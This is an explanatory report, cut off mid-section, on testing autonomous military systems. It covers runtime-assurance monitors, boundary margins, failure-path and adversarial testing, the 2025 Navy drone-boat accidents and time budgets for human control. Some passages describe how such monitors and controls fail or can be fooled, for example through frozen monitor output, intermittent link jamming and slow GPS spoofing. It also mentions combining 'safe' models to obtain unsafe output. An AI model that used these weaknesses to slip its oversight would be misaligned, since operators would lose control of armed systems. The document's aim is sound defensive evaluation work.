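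Emergent behavior is behavior of an assembled system that testers cannot trace to any one component. It may be useful, and designers sometimes want it. DoD's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a companion guidebook on developmental test and evaluation, lists it as an area where testing is critical to avoid costly rework.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning system in which separate AI agents model supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each agent can produce a sound plan, but the plans may assume different timelines or different positions for the same forces. A tester who examined the agents one at a time would miss this conflict, because it appears only when the system combines their plans.

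Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) ran an experiment on deliberate misuse. An attacker who combined two supposedly safe models got unsafe outputs 43% of the time, compared with at most 3% when attacking either model alone. The attacker chose the combination on purpose, so the result does not show how often safe parts make an unsafe whole by accident. It does show that testing the parts, though much cheaper than testing the whole, can't establish that the whole is safe.

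### Finding the cause of a failure

Suppose the aircraft crosses its boundary during a test. The range's tracking equipment records where it went, but the same track could have several causes. The aircraft's satellite receiver may have reported the wrong position, which is a sensing error. Its world model, the internal record of its surroundings and its own state, may have held an old boundary. It may have located itself correctly but decided that it had room for one more pass. Or it may have ordered the turn in time, but the controls responded too slowly in the crosswind. According to DoD's guidebook, noise or delay at one stage can grow into larger errors at later stages, so a failure may start earlier than the stage where it becomes visible.

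Writing before investigators had finished, Sparrow and colleagues offer explicitly speculative explanations for the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The car's software may have misclassified her as harmless debris, misjudged her position on the road, or wrongly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Or it may have detected the danger but left the response to the safety driver, because the detector gave too many false alarms for the designers to let the car brake on its own. Better perception software would address some of these causes. If the designers had deliberately left the response to the driver, the remedy would be to change the driver's job.

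A program also needs to know the cause of a fault to judge whether it can repair it. The IDA paper gives the example of a radar that detects targets by their motion. If the radar misses fast vehicles, something is broken and engineers should be able to fix it. If it confuses slow vehicles with wind-blown objects, they can raise the detection threshold, but then the radar will miss more real targets. If a stationary target looks exactly like a rock, there may be no design that can tell them apart, and the program has to accept the fault or change the mission. Engineers know which of these cases they face with radar, but according to Sparrow and colleagues, no theory yet predicts which problems are easy and which are hard for many autonomous functions.

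### Searching for failures

If ordinary trials are unlikely to reach the dangerous conditions, testers can use an automated search to look for them. Software runs the system in simulation, scores each run by how close it came to failure, and uses the scores to choose the next runs. For the aircraft, the score might be its smallest distance from the boundary. After a thousand runs spread over all ten factors, the software might find that this distance shrinks rapidly between winds of 12 and 14 meters per second when navigation drops out, and use the next thousand runs to test those conditions.

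DoD's guidebook describes tools that flag outliers, meaning results far from the average, and tools that search for places where results change quickly. The second type directly addresses the main weakness of pairwise testing because it can search between the levels that the testers chose.

When the search software finds a breach and testers reproduce it in flight, they learn that the aircraft can fail in those conditions and where to use their remaining flying hours, but not how often it will fail in service. If 400 of 10,000 simulated runs end in a breach, that does not mean the aircraft would breach its limits in 4% of real search missions, because the software chose many of those runs because they were dangerous. A statistician could correct for this by weighting each run according to how often its conditions occur in service, but those frequencies are unknown.

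A search that finds no breach is harder to interpret, because the aircraft may be sound or the simulation may lack the glare or receiver fault that would cause one. Sparrow and colleagues consider efficient search one key to the problem but accept that it "may not be sufficient".

In failure path testing, testers deliberately feed the system invalid inputs, cut its network connection or limit its computer's memory, and check that it fails in a controlled manner. This is a good way to check that the aircraft's weapons lock within 2 seconds when a condition no longer holds. But it can confirm the response only to faults that testers inject, and DoD concedes that mapping every path to failure is difficult in a complex system.

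### Playing the enemy

In adversarial testing, a team plays the enemy. It might jam the communications link, transmit false satellite signals or disguise a truck as a radar. The directive on autonomous weapons requires the weapons to work against an enemy who adapts, so a weapons program can hardly do without such tests. One advantage of these tests is that the testers don't need to see inside the system.

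A test attack can prove that a system has a weakness, but if the attack fails, the system may still have weaknesses that the team could not find with the equipment and time it had. A real enemy may have years to study captured aircraft and take them apart.

Against an intelligent opponent, a low failure rate in past trials is poor evidence of a low rate in future. Suppose a certain decoy fools the aircraft every time, but objects resembling it turn up by chance in only 0.1% of searches. The aircraft has about a 74% chance of passing the 299-search test. Once the enemy discovers that the decoy works, it will set out as many as it can, and the failure rate could approach 100%. It is more useful to know how hard the weakness is to find, how much it would cost to exploit, and how quickly the program could correct it. An adversarial test can give at least a rough indication of the first two.

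### Recording internal decisions

To find the cause of a failure, testers need records from inside the system. DoD's guidebook calls collecting them cognitive instrumentation. The system logs its sensor readings, its internal picture of the surroundings and the steps that led to each decision, and testers compare these with the actual conditions. If an aircraft crosses a boundary and its log for that moment shows a position 2 kilometers from the true one, testers know to investigate navigation first, not the flight controls. The program has to secure access to these records in its contract.

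Testers can also use the internal records to find successes that happened for the wrong reason. For example, the aircraft might have turned back in time on every test flight because it mistook a road along the edge of the range for an obstacle. Its test results would be perfect, but testers could see from the log that it would probably have kept going without the road. I think this is the most valuable use of internal records, because most of the evidence consists of successes, and this affects how far anyone can trust them.

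Interpreting the records is difficult. Sparrow and colleagues point out that a machine's world model usually looks nothing like a person's, so testers have to translate it and then know what a correct one would contain for the mission. A world model can also be accurate but incomplete. A vehicle that records how well its wheels grip, but not the temperature, may brake badly on ice even though every entry in its world model is true. DoD warns of too much data, extra engineering costs and learned components whose outputs testers still can't explain from the logs. It also acknowledges that few resources for this kind of instrumentation exist yet.

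Richard and colleagues point out that a log may show that an agent consulted a memory before it changed its behavior, without showing that the memory caused the change. To test for a cause, researchers can alter the memory, hold everything else constant, and run the agent again. They can also replay a recorded run with its original inputs, but a replay reproduces only what the recorder captured.

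Even good test records cover only the trials that took place. Testers can use them to reason about untried conditions, but the records do not show what the system would do under those conditions.

### Systems that the test manual leaves out

Manual 5000.101 directs operational testers to use up-to-date methods, including combinatorial testing and fuzz testing (feeding a system malformed or unexpected inputs). It also requires them to characterize emergent behavior as a system learns and changes. But it focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a component on labeled examples, and its opening section states that it "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI".

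The manual omits reinforcement learning and generative AI, which are among the methods whose behavior is hardest to predict. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and developers can use it to teach a vehicle to maneuver. Generative AI produces new text, images or plans. The manual would seem to cover only part of an aircraft that recognized radars with supervised learning and steered with reinforcement learning.

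Programs must still test their systems despite the exclusion. The directive's requirements apply to autonomous weapons regardless of the type of AI they use, and the 2025 guidebook covers autonomous systems generally. But the exclusion leaves a program without an agreed procedure for operational tests, so it has to negotiate one with its reviewers.

DoD committed in 2024 to updating the manual once procedures for these types of AI matured. There is no clear sign that it has done so, but this does not confirm that the exclusion still stands. A program should check the Department of War's (DoW's) official list of issuances, which gives the date of each change. Some manuals from 2026 use the prefix DoWM instead of DoDM, so searching only for the old number might miss a new edition.

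Meanwhile, the department is buying the technology. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, which uses AI agents to continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Such agents pursue a goal over many steps, choosing their own sources and tools, retaining what they learn, and sometimes delegating work to other agents.

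Richard and colleagues examined how much confidence existing test methods can justify in such systems. They screened 26 public documents, mainly from US, UK and NATO organizations, extracted 240 testing practices, and worked out what each one assumes about the system under test. In July and August 2026, they also interviewed about a dozen people from testing, acquisition, AI evaluation and military AI policy.

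One analysis identifies eight assumptions behind testing and concludes that agentic systems weaken all of them. One assumption is that repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process. An agent's early choices affect its later ones, so a small difference at the start can lead to a quite different plan. Two staffs who give the system the same problem may therefore get different answers without either making a mistake.

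An agent that keeps a memory across watches carries its earlier inferences forward, so its behavior can change while the software version stays the same. Ordinary rules would not prompt a retest, because testers treat evidence as valid until someone declares a change to the system. Testers also assume that the objective is fixed. If a system reorders a commander's priorities, it may have responded correctly to new intelligence or misread what the commander wanted, and the output can look identical in both cases.

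The study still leaves a role for testing. It finds no support in the documented record for a broad claim that an agentic system as a whole will behave acceptably, but it proposes ten narrower claims that programs might be able to support as methods mature. One is that the agent is trustworthy in a defined role and context. Another is that testers can tell a real change in behavior from ordinary variation between runs. To support the second claim, testers would run the same task many times from the same starting memory, measure how much the results vary, and then look for later behavior outside that range.

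The study included no experiments, and its conclusions about weaknesses are inferred from descriptions of the methods and of agentic systems. Public documents omit classified work and much of what experienced test crews do informally, so a gap in the documents may not be a gap in practice. The interviewees were chosen through personal relationships. Many of the remedies discussed are recent proposals that nobody has validated in military command. Human supervision is among the eight strained assumptions, but the study did not assess how a program could show that this supervision works. The study also excluded rule-based systems and classical machine learning, so its findings don't transfer automatically to an aircraft with a conventional image recognizer. A test team could reasonably use the eight assumptions as a checklist for its own plan, but it would need evidence about its own system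 to conclude that any of them fails.

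## Showing that a system stays within its limits

No program can fly enough searches to show how the notional aircraft's complex software behaves in every situation. For some limits, the program can instead add a small, separate device that turns the aircraft back before the boundary, whatever the complex software has commanded. It can then concentrate its evidence on that device. This works only for limits that a simple device can check.

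### Limits to measure and limits to interpret

Limits on area, time and speed are easy to monitor because sensors can measure all three. A monitor compares the aircraft's position with the boundary, its clock with the deadline, or its airspeed with the maximum, and each comparison takes a few lines of code. Limits that depend on the system's mode, or phase of operation, are almost as easy to monitor. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) gives the example of armed weapons, which are acceptable while a system engages a target but not during logistics. A monitor can enforce that limit by reading the current mode and the position of the arming switch.

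Software has to infer whether an object is a school bus or whether civilians are nearby, because no sensor measures these things directly. A camera, for example, measures only light. To check the software's inference about a bus, a monitor would have to recognize buses itself. A monitor simple enough to verify can't do that, because any monitor that recognizes buses is about as hard to verify as the recognizer it is supposed to check.

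A second recognizer may help, but less than it appears to, because both can fail for the same reason. Suppose each misses 2% of school buses. If their misses are independent, both miss the same bus in 0.04% of cases. If half of the first recognizer's misses have a cause that also makes the second miss, such as a gap in shared training pictures, both miss in at least 1% of cases, which is at least 25 times as often.

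A program can replace part of an interpretive limit with measurable ones. For example, a monitor could block the aircraft's weapon unless the target's radio signal matches that of a listed enemy radar and the target is more than a kilometer from every listed protected site. That would prevent many mistakes, but it would still allow an attack on a real enemy radar with civilians standing beside it.

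The 2021 guide also recommends that autonomous functions attack only targets that an authorized person has defined in advance. A person then does some of the interpretation before launch, but that judgment goes out of date. A commander who sees an empty valley at noon can't know who will be there at half past twelve. Limits on area and time therefore help protect civilians, because they restrict how much the situation can change between the commander's judgment and the attack.

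### How runtime assurance works

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the pilot to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the Air Force had begun installing less than two years earlier, detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

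*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the episode to introduce runtime assurance. The design has a primary controller, a monitor that tracks the aircraft's state, a switching rule that determines when to intervene, and a backup controller that then takes over with a simple maneuver. The primary controller was the pilot in the F-16, and in the search aircraft it would be the complex software that plans the search and steers. A boundary monitor does not need information about why that software is heading for the edge, just as Auto GCAS did not need information about why the pilot had stopped flying.

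Each part needs different evidence:

- For the primary controller, the program has to show that it cannot bypass the monitor, overwrite its memory or starve it of computing time. It does not have to prove that the primary controller respects the boundary.
- For the monitor, it has to show that the inputs are accurate enough, that they arrive on time, and that a failure of the monitor is detectable.
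- For the switching rule, it has to show that the switch comes early enough for the backup to succeed from every state the aircraft might be in.
- For the backup controller, it has to show that the maneuver keeps the aircraft inside the limit and ends somewhere the aircraft can safely remain.

The search software may contain a neural network with millions of learned values, while a boundary rule may fit on a page. The program still has to prove that the aircraft stays inside the boundary, but most of the proof now concerns the rule. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this proof gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. A program that retrains its search software every month could therefore keep its boundary evidence, provided the update doesn't change the aircraft's weight, speed or control timing. It would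 still have to retest whether the new software finds radars and tells them from other objects.

The 2021 guide recommends the same approach, which it calls a "deterministic checkpoint". Deterministic software always gives the same output for the same input, which makes it far easier to verify, although it can be consistently wrong. The guide cites ASTM F3269-17, a 2017 standard for uncrewed aircraft that puts a trusted monitor and one or more trusted recovery functions around a complex, untrusted function. The guide also counts a human who reviews the machine's plan as a possible checkpoint, but a program that relies on a person needs evidence that the person will notice the problem in time.

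Hobbs and colleagues caution against treating a good backup as a substitute for a good primary controller. Suppose the monitor and backup together fail once in every 1,000 times the aircraft needs them, and the aircraft approaches an edge about nine times per search. If the search software never turns in time by itself, the aircraft needs the backup on all nine approaches, and about 0.9% of searches contain a breach, which barely meets the 1% requirement. If the aircraft needs the backup on only one approach in a hundred, the figure falls to about 0.009%.

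The design also makes testing faster. Testers can start the aircraft a short distance from the edge with its primary controller set to steer outward, so every run requires an intervention. If a run takes one minute, they can collect about 3,000 interventions in 50 flying hours, whereas 3,000 full searches would take 1,500 hours.

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook lists added complexity, a heavier computing load and more verification work as drawbacks of runtime assurance. It also warns that defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. This is difficult because an aircraft can still be inside its permitted area when it is too late to turn to avoid leaving it.

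### Choosing the moment to switch

A car moving at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall still satisfies the limit of not hitting the wall, but no driver could prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that satisfies the limit now, from the safe set, which contains the states from which the controller can keep satisfying it indefinitely. The switching rule has to keep the system in the safe set.

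A car that brakes at a steady rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop from speed v, so its safe set is every state in which it is at least that far from the wall. At 30 meters per second, with braking of 6 meters per second squared, it needs 75 meters. With worn brakes that slow it at only 3 meters per second squared, it needs 150 meters. The safe set therefore depends on the backup, and a program that verifies the switching rule with one set of brakes can't assume that the rule holds with another.

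A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in midair, so its backup needs a maneuver it can continue, such as a circle. Engineers show that the aircraft stays within its limits both on the way to the circle and while circling. The aircraft can circle only until its fuel runs out, so the backup for the search aircraft would also need a route home and enough fuel in reserve to fly it.

Engineers can calculate the safe set in advance and store it, or have the aircraft simulate its backup maneuver many times a second and switch to that maneuver while the simulated path is still acceptable. Calculating in advance leaves less work for the onboard computer, but for a complicated vehicle it may be impossible or may produce a safe set much smaller than the real one. Simulating in flight handles changing surroundings better, but the predictions get less accurate as the maneuver gets longer.

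The simulation also checks only separate points along the path, so the aircraft could in principle leave the area and return between two checks. This hardly matters for the search aircraft, because points one second apart are 50 meters apart, and on a turn with a radius of 255 meters the path between them bulges outward by only about 1.2 meters.

The program must also decide when the primary controller gets control back. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the aircraft is back in the safe set. If a fault in the search software keeps steering the aircraft outward, it may repeatedly leave and re-enter the safe set for the rest of the mission. A latched system keeps the backup in control until a stated condition is met, such as an operator's approval. This is safer if a fault persists but sacrifices more of the mission. Some designs avoid a full handover by altering the primary controller's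 command only as much as safety requires.

### The aircraft's boundary margin

The search aircraft flies at 50 meters per second and banks at up to 45 degrees. In still air, an aircraft at speed v and bank angle φ turns with radius

r = v² / (g tan φ) = 50² / (9.81 × 1) ≈ 255 m

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the aircraft flies straight at the boundary and turns through 90 degrees, it advances by one radius before it is flying parallel to the line. If the system takes half a second to respond, the aircraft covers another 25 meters before the turn begins. Its position may also be wrong by 30 meters. The monitor therefore has to switch at least 255 + 25 + 30 = 310 meters from the boundary.

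If the aircraft loses satellite navigation, it estimates its position from motion sensors, and in this example the error grows by 2 meters per second. After a minute, the error and the margin have both grown by 120 meters, bringing the margin to 430 meters. Flying that long conflicts with the requirement to return home once the position error may exceed 50 meters. Starting from 30 meters, the error reaches 50 meters after 10 seconds, so an enemy could end the mission with brief jamming. If the commander wants the aircraft to search for a minute without satellites, the requirement has to allow an error of 150 meters and the aircraft has to keep the 430-meter margin.

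The 310-meter margin also assumes still air, but the requirement covers wind up to 15 meters per second. With that wind behind it, the aircraft approaches the edge at 65 meters per second over the ground, and the wind keeps pushing it outward during the turn. It travels 33 meters toward the edge during the delay instead of 25, and about 387 during the turn instead of 255. Adding the position error brings the margin to about 450 meters.

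| Conditions | Margin | Share of the area left if the aircraft keeps this far from every edge |
|---|---|---|
| Still air, satellite navigation | 310 m | 88% |
| Still air, one minute without satellites | 430 m | 84% |
| 15 m/s wind toward the edge, satellite navigation | 450 m | 83% |
| 15 m/s wind toward the edge, one minute without satellites | 570 m | 78% |

None of these margins leaves the 90% of the area that the aircraft might have to search, unless its sensors can cover the outer strip from inside. A more exact rule would recover some of the lost area, because an aircraft flying parallel to the boundary can be much closer to it than one flying straight at it. Hobbs and colleagues analyze a vehicle that always turns the same way, and their result scales directly to the aircraft. If the aircraft has turn radius r and flies at an angle α to the shortest line to the boundary, it advances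 r(1 − sin α) toward the boundary when it turns away, and r(1 + sin α) when it has to turn toward the boundary first. At 45 degrees, these distances are 75 and 435 meters. A backup that always turned left would sometimes need two radii, and its still-air margin would be about 540 meters after adding the delay and position error.

Corners are harder for a monitor that checks each edge separately. Suppose the aircraft flies diagonally into a corner and the monitor switches to the backup 310 meters from both edges. A left turn takes the aircraft away from one edge, but it has to turn much further to avoid the other, which requires 435 meters plus about 18 for the delay. It would cross that edge by roughly 140 meters, even with perfect position data. A right turn has the same problem. A monitor that simulates the backup path against the whole boundary would catch this, as would a stored rule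 that treats corners separately. Flights that approach only the middle of each side would not reveal the problem.

The sum also leaves out the time the aircraft takes to reach its full bank. If it needs two seconds to roll into the turn, it advances about another 55 meters in still air. An engineer will capture this extra distance by measuring the whole maneuver in flight rather than copying the radius from a formula.

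The boundary for weapons needs a separate calculation. The turn radius doesn't matter here because the monitor can lock the weapon without turning the aircraft. But a glide bomb released well inside the boundary may still land outside it, so the monitor would have to check where the weapon could land as well as where the aircraft is.

### What a proof adds

Testers can fly the backup from hundreds of starting positions, but in use it could have to start from any of infinitely many. Formal verification uses mathematics to cover all of them. In model checking, engineers build a finite model of the system, and a program examines every state the model can reach. In theorem proving, they use software to help construct a logical proof. Static analysis examines the code without running it and can find faults such as two processes waiting forever for each other.

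A theorem about the boundary might state that the backup keeps the aircraft inside if the position error is at most 30 meters, the response takes at most half a second, the airspeed is at most 50 meters per second, the aircraft immediately achieves a 45-degree bank, and the air is still. If engineers tried to prove this for the simple rule that checks each edge separately, the proof would fail because of the corners, and they would discover the fault before anyone had built an aircraft. Many proof tools would also show a path that crosses the boundary.

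The proof covers every state in the model, but it applies only when the conditions after "if" are true. If wing damage limits the bank to 35 degrees, the turn radius grows to about 364 meters and the aircraft crosses the line, even though the proof contains no error. Hobbs and colleagues note more generally that guarantees derived from a model no longer hold if the real system departs significantly from it. Engineers can allow for some of these departures by proving the result for a range of winds and errors, but they have to set that range using measurement and judgment.

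Testers have to check the proof's assumptions by measuring how often the position error exceeds 30 meters, how long the slowest response takes and how steeply a fully loaded aircraft can bank. If the error exceeds 30 meters in 2% of searches, the proof does not cover those searches. Engineers also have to show that the software on the aircraft matches the model they proved correct.

According to the 2025 guidebook, formal verification needs scarce expertise, can require too much computing for large systems, and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world. The 2021 guide adds that learned components may have no specification to verify them against. For example, there is no mathematical definition of what a school bus looks like in every photograph. A program with little money for proofs should probably spend it on verifying a boundary monitor, which is small and has an easily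 defined task.

A proof that the aircraft stays inside the authorized area can't show that the operator entered the right area. If the operator mistypes one digit of a coordinate, the aircraft may search a neighboring country, and the monitor will enforce the wrong boundary.

### Testing the failure paths

The conditions in a proof are a good guide to what testers should break. Failure path testing is most informative when the fault comes at the worst moment. For the search aircraft, that moment is usually when it is armed, close to the margin and flying outward with the wind behind it. If testers disconnect satellite navigation while the aircraft is circling in the middle of the area, nearly any response will pass.

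#### Lost navigation

Testers block the satellite signal and compare the aircraft's estimate of its position error with the actual error, which they measure from the ground. The size of the error matters less than whether the aircraft underestimates it. An aircraft that is 200 meters off and reports a possible error of 250 meters will lock its weapons in time, but one that is 80 meters off and reports 20 will carry on. Jamming real satellite signals is difficult and expensive on most ranges. *Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms* (Livermore and Leonard, 2020), a handbook for Air Force flight testers, suggests simulating the loss of GPS and degraded sensors on an aircraft in flight.

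#### Lost link

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007), which the 2021 guide updates, recommended that a system go into a predetermined state if it loses its command link or receives corrupted commands. This is easy when the link is cut completely, and the notional aircraft locks its weapons after 5 seconds without a link. But if an enemy repeatedly jams the link for 4 seconds and lets it recover for a fraction of a second, the timer keeps restarting, and the aircraft stays armed although the operator has almost no control. Testers should therefore try interrupted, delayed and corrupted links. An engineer could fix this particular flaw by making the timer count the total time without a link in the past minute.

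#### Deceived sensors

The notional aircraft checks for false satellite signals by comparing its satellite position with the one from its motion sensors. This check detects a sudden jump of 2 kilometers. But aircraft commonly use satellite positions to correct their motion sensors, so an enemy could mislead both by shifting the false position by 1 meter per second, which is less than the sensors' normal drift. The two positions would stay close together as both became less accurate, and after ten minutes the aircraft's calculated position would be wrong by 600 meters. A test that includes only sudden jumps will therefore make the aircraft seem safer than it is. To defend against the slow shift, the aircraft needs another source of position, such as a camera that matches landmarks.

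#### A failed monitor

Testers should stop the monitor's program, freeze its output and feed it old data. Freezing the output is the most revealing test, because if the last message was "safe" and the rest of the aircraft keeps using it, the protection is gone and nobody can tell. A better design requires a new "safe" message several times a second. If one fails to arrive, the system locks the weapons and starts the backup. This fits the 2021 guide's advice to consider a system unsafe until someone can verify a safe state.

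The guide also recommends separating safety software from the rest, physically and functionally, and minimizing common-cause failures. A monitor that shares a power supply with the primary controller may fail when the aircraft needs it. If the two share a satellite receiver, a receiver error will give both the wrong position relative to the boundary. Testers can look for these links by cutting one shared supply or data source at a time, and an engineer can find many of them more cheaply by checking a wiring diagram.

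#### A backup that is unsafe in that place

The 2021 guide defines a safe state by the risk in a particular mode and environment, so a backup maneuver that is safe on an empty test range may not be safe elsewhere. A turn back from the boundary may lead into a hillside or another aircraft. Circling may keep the aircraft within range of enemy guns, and the shortest route home may pass over a friendly air-defense unit that has not been told to expect the aircraft. The program has to state where the backup maneuver is safe and give mission planners a way to check.

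Backups can also conflict. If a boundary monitor commands a left turn while a collision monitor commands a right one, the aircraft needs a rule for which takes priority. Livermore and Leonard note that engineers can run several runtime assurance algorithms in series and provide several recovery controllers. Each addition makes the aircraft more capable, but it also creates more combinations to verify and reduces the advantage of having only a small part to prove. For the search aircraft, a program might reasonably rank avoiding a collision above staying inside the area, as long as the weapons lock when the aircraft leaves it.

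Once testers have automated a fault test in simulation, they can repeat it after every software update with little extra work. The 2025 guidebook recommends this because an update can break a response that used to work.

### Limits while testing is under way

A program must also keep the system within limits during testing, before the program has evidence that the system can do so by itself. Livermore and Leonard recommend runtime assurance for this purpose and compare its effect to a "sandbox" in which untested software can operate. The Air Force Test Pilot School has flown autonomous functions this way on a modified Learjet and a modified F-16, whose protection systems keep them from going out of control.

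The protection that keeps a system within its limits during a test may belong to the test range rather than the product, in which case the fielded system won't have it. If a range monitor has to turn a search aircraft back in 5 of 300 searches, the aircraft has completed all 300 without a breach but has failed the requirement five times. Testers should record every intervention and report it to the decision authority, and the contract should state how interventions count.

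Two accidents with uncrewed US Navy boats in 2025 show what can happen when limits fail during testing. The first was on June 23 at Channel Islands Harbor in California. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561*, a boat under tow reportedly received an inadvertent command and accelerated. It capsized the support boat and threw the captain into the water. The captain was rescued and declined medical attention. BlackSea Technologies built the towed boat, according to DroneXL's *US Navy Drone Boat Program Faces Crashes* (2025).

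The second was in July, during a Navy test off the California coast designed to showcase leading autonomous boats. Reuters obtained videos and reported on August 20 that one boat stalled unexpectedly. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, another boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. BlackSea and its competitor Saronic had each built one of the boats, and DroneXL reports that BlackSea's was the moving one. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes it as approaching at high speed and hitting a wave just before it rode up onto the other boat.

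The sequence of events is clearer than the causes. The videos show the collision, but much of the explanation comes from people familiar with the program who spoke to Reuters, not from an official finding. The database attributes the towing accident to software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boat's onboard systems and external autonomy software. TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025), which retells the Reuters report, also mentions software, communications and people. These accounts don't establish how much each contributed, which matters because better training won't fix a faulty interface.

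The glitch can explain why the first boat stopped, but not why the second boat hit it. The second boat may have failed to detect the first, detected it but expected it to move, or followed a fixed route with no means of avoiding it. Stopping did not make the first boat safe, because it was in the path of a fast one. Whether "stop the engine" is a safe backup for a fault therefore depends on what else is moving nearby. Test staff could reduce this risk with a command that slows or diverts every other boat as soon as one stalls, sent over a link that doesn't depend on the autonomy software.

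The towing accident involved one of the easiest limits to enforce. A boat under tow should not be able to start its engine, and this can be checked without interpreting the surroundings. A physical switch that disconnects the engine from every computer on board would have stopped the boat from accelerating, whether the command came from a person or software. The test plan could require the crew to open that switch and check that the engine ignores a start command before anyone attaches the tow line.

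## Showing that people keep control

A boundary monitor can turn the notional aircraft back without human help, but it can't recognize a school bus parked beside a radar. The program relies on an operator to notice such hazards and stop the attack. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman et al., 2024), a summary of a session at a Seoul conference on responsible military AI, reports that developers often assume a person will correct the machine's errors, but testers generally don't check this assumption.

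### Five parts of control

To keep control of the aircraft, an operator has to know what it is doing, predict what it will do next, notice when it does something else, have the authority and means to intervene, and act in time. Testers can check each of these separately.

To find out what operators know, testers can pause a simulated mission without warning, hide the displays, and ask where each aircraft is, whether it is armed, and what it is about to attack. They then compare the answers with the simulator's record. Asking operators how well informed they feel is easier but less reliable, because an operator can feel well informed and be wrong about which aircraft is armed. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems also calls for more than surveys of users' opinions.

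Testers can measure how well operators predict the aircraft's behavior by asking them what it will do in the next 30 seconds. If there are four plausible answers, an operator who guesses will be right 25% of the time, so a score of 40% is not impressive. Some questions should concern an aircraft that has just lost navigation or is flying over unfamiliar terrain, because that is when the operator is most likely to need to intervene.

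Tests can easily overlook whether operators have the authority to intervene. If an operator needs a commander's permission to press the stop button, the test has to include the call to the commander. Authority also depends on orders, which can change faster than hardware. Tan describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack alone, although an operator makes the final decision. If a unit later let such a drone attack unless the operator objected, tests in which operators approved every attack would provide little evidence of whether they could stop one.

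DoD's Manual 5000.101 tells operational testers to evaluate most of these parts, though it doesn't organize them this way.

| Part of control | Possible test | What the manual asks testers to evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what the system is doing | Pause a simulated mission, hide the displays and ask about position, mode and target | Whether the user can interpret the system's actions and decisions |
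| Predicting it | Ask what the system will do next and compare the answer with what it does | Whether the user can predict its actions, including outside its expected performance |
| Noticing a departure | Introduce a fault unannounced and record whether the operator reports it | Whether the user can recognize unexpected behavior |
| Authority and means | Follow the unit's real orders and procedures for stopping an attack | The instructions and resources that users receive |
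| Acting in time | Time the whole sequence, from the reason to stop until the weapon locks | Whether the user can react so as to prevent an unintended outcome |

The manual also lists response time and workload, but defines them as how quickly the system responds to the user and how much work the system can handle. A program could report excellent figures for both without measuring how quickly a person responds or how much work that person can handle. The list doesn't mention authority either. The guidebook does call for clear, testable rules on who has authority and how the person and the machine hand over control. It also recommends testing under stress, heavy workload and fatigue, though it says that measures of how people and autonomous systems work together are not yet mature.

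### What a working stop button shows

A reliable stop button shows only that the operator has the means to stop an attack. It adds little if the other parts of control are weak.

For example, operators might notice a reason to stop in 80% of cases, understand it in 90% of those, and decide quickly enough in 90% of those. With a button that works 99.9% of the time, they would stop about 64.7% of the attacks they should stop. A perfect button would raise this to 64.8%. If the program instead got operators to notice 95% of the reasons to stop, perhaps with a better display, they would stop about 77%.

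A button is easy to inspect, and its reliability is easy to improve, so a program may spend too much of its effort there.

### A time budget

Another notional weapon is a missile that searches for enemy radars by itself while an operator watches its video over a satellite link. After the missile selects a radar and begins its approach, a school bus pulls up beside the radar. The times below are illustrative.

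| Step | Time | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The video reaches the operator | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| The operator notices the bus | 4 s | 5.5 s |
| The operator understands what it means | 6 s | 11.5 s |
| The operator decides to abort | 3 s | 14.5 s |
| The command reaches the missile | 1.5 s | 16 s |
| The missile turns away | 1 s | 17 s |

If the missile has to turn away within 12 seconds of the bus appearing, the operator must send the command within 9.5 seconds. At that point the operator is still working out what the bus means. The missile has a live link, a trained operator and an abort command that works every time, but the operator can't decide soon enough to control it.

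A faster link would not be enough, because the operator would need 13 seconds even if the video, the command and the turn took no time. The program has to shorten the human steps or remove some of them. Software that draws a box around any moving vehicle might cut the time to notice from 4 seconds to 1. A standing order to abort whenever a vehicle stops near the target might cut understanding from 6 seconds to 2 and deciding from 3 to 1. Together, these changes would bring the total down to 8 seconds, but operators would then also abort when the vehicle was an enemy truck. The commander has to decide whether that is acceptable.

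Showing the operator the target earlier helps only with hazards that are already present then. An extra minute to study the radar makes no difference if a bus arrives 12 seconds before the missile can last be diverted.

The operator can be in time on average and still be late in many cases. Suppose the whole sequence takes an average of 11 seconds, with a standard deviation of 3 seconds. If the times follow a normal distribution, the operator is too late about 37% of the time. With the same standard deviation, the average would have to be about 7 seconds for the operator to be in time in 95% of cases. The real requirement may be stricter, because human response times often include a few very slow ones. Testers should therefore report how many interventions came too late, as well as the average time.

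An abort can take longer when one operator supervises several weapons. If two missiles need attention at once and the operator handles them in turn, the second abort takes about 30 seconds, because the operator spends 13 seconds on the first missile before starting on the second. A test with one missile per operator would not reveal this delay.

The time available to the operator may also shrink after the tests. In its revised targeting doctrine, the Pentagon expects AI to shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle", the time from detecting a target to firing at it, according to NDTV. A program that speeds up its weapon needs to redo its time budget, because an operator who was fast enough before may now be too slow.

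### When the link fails

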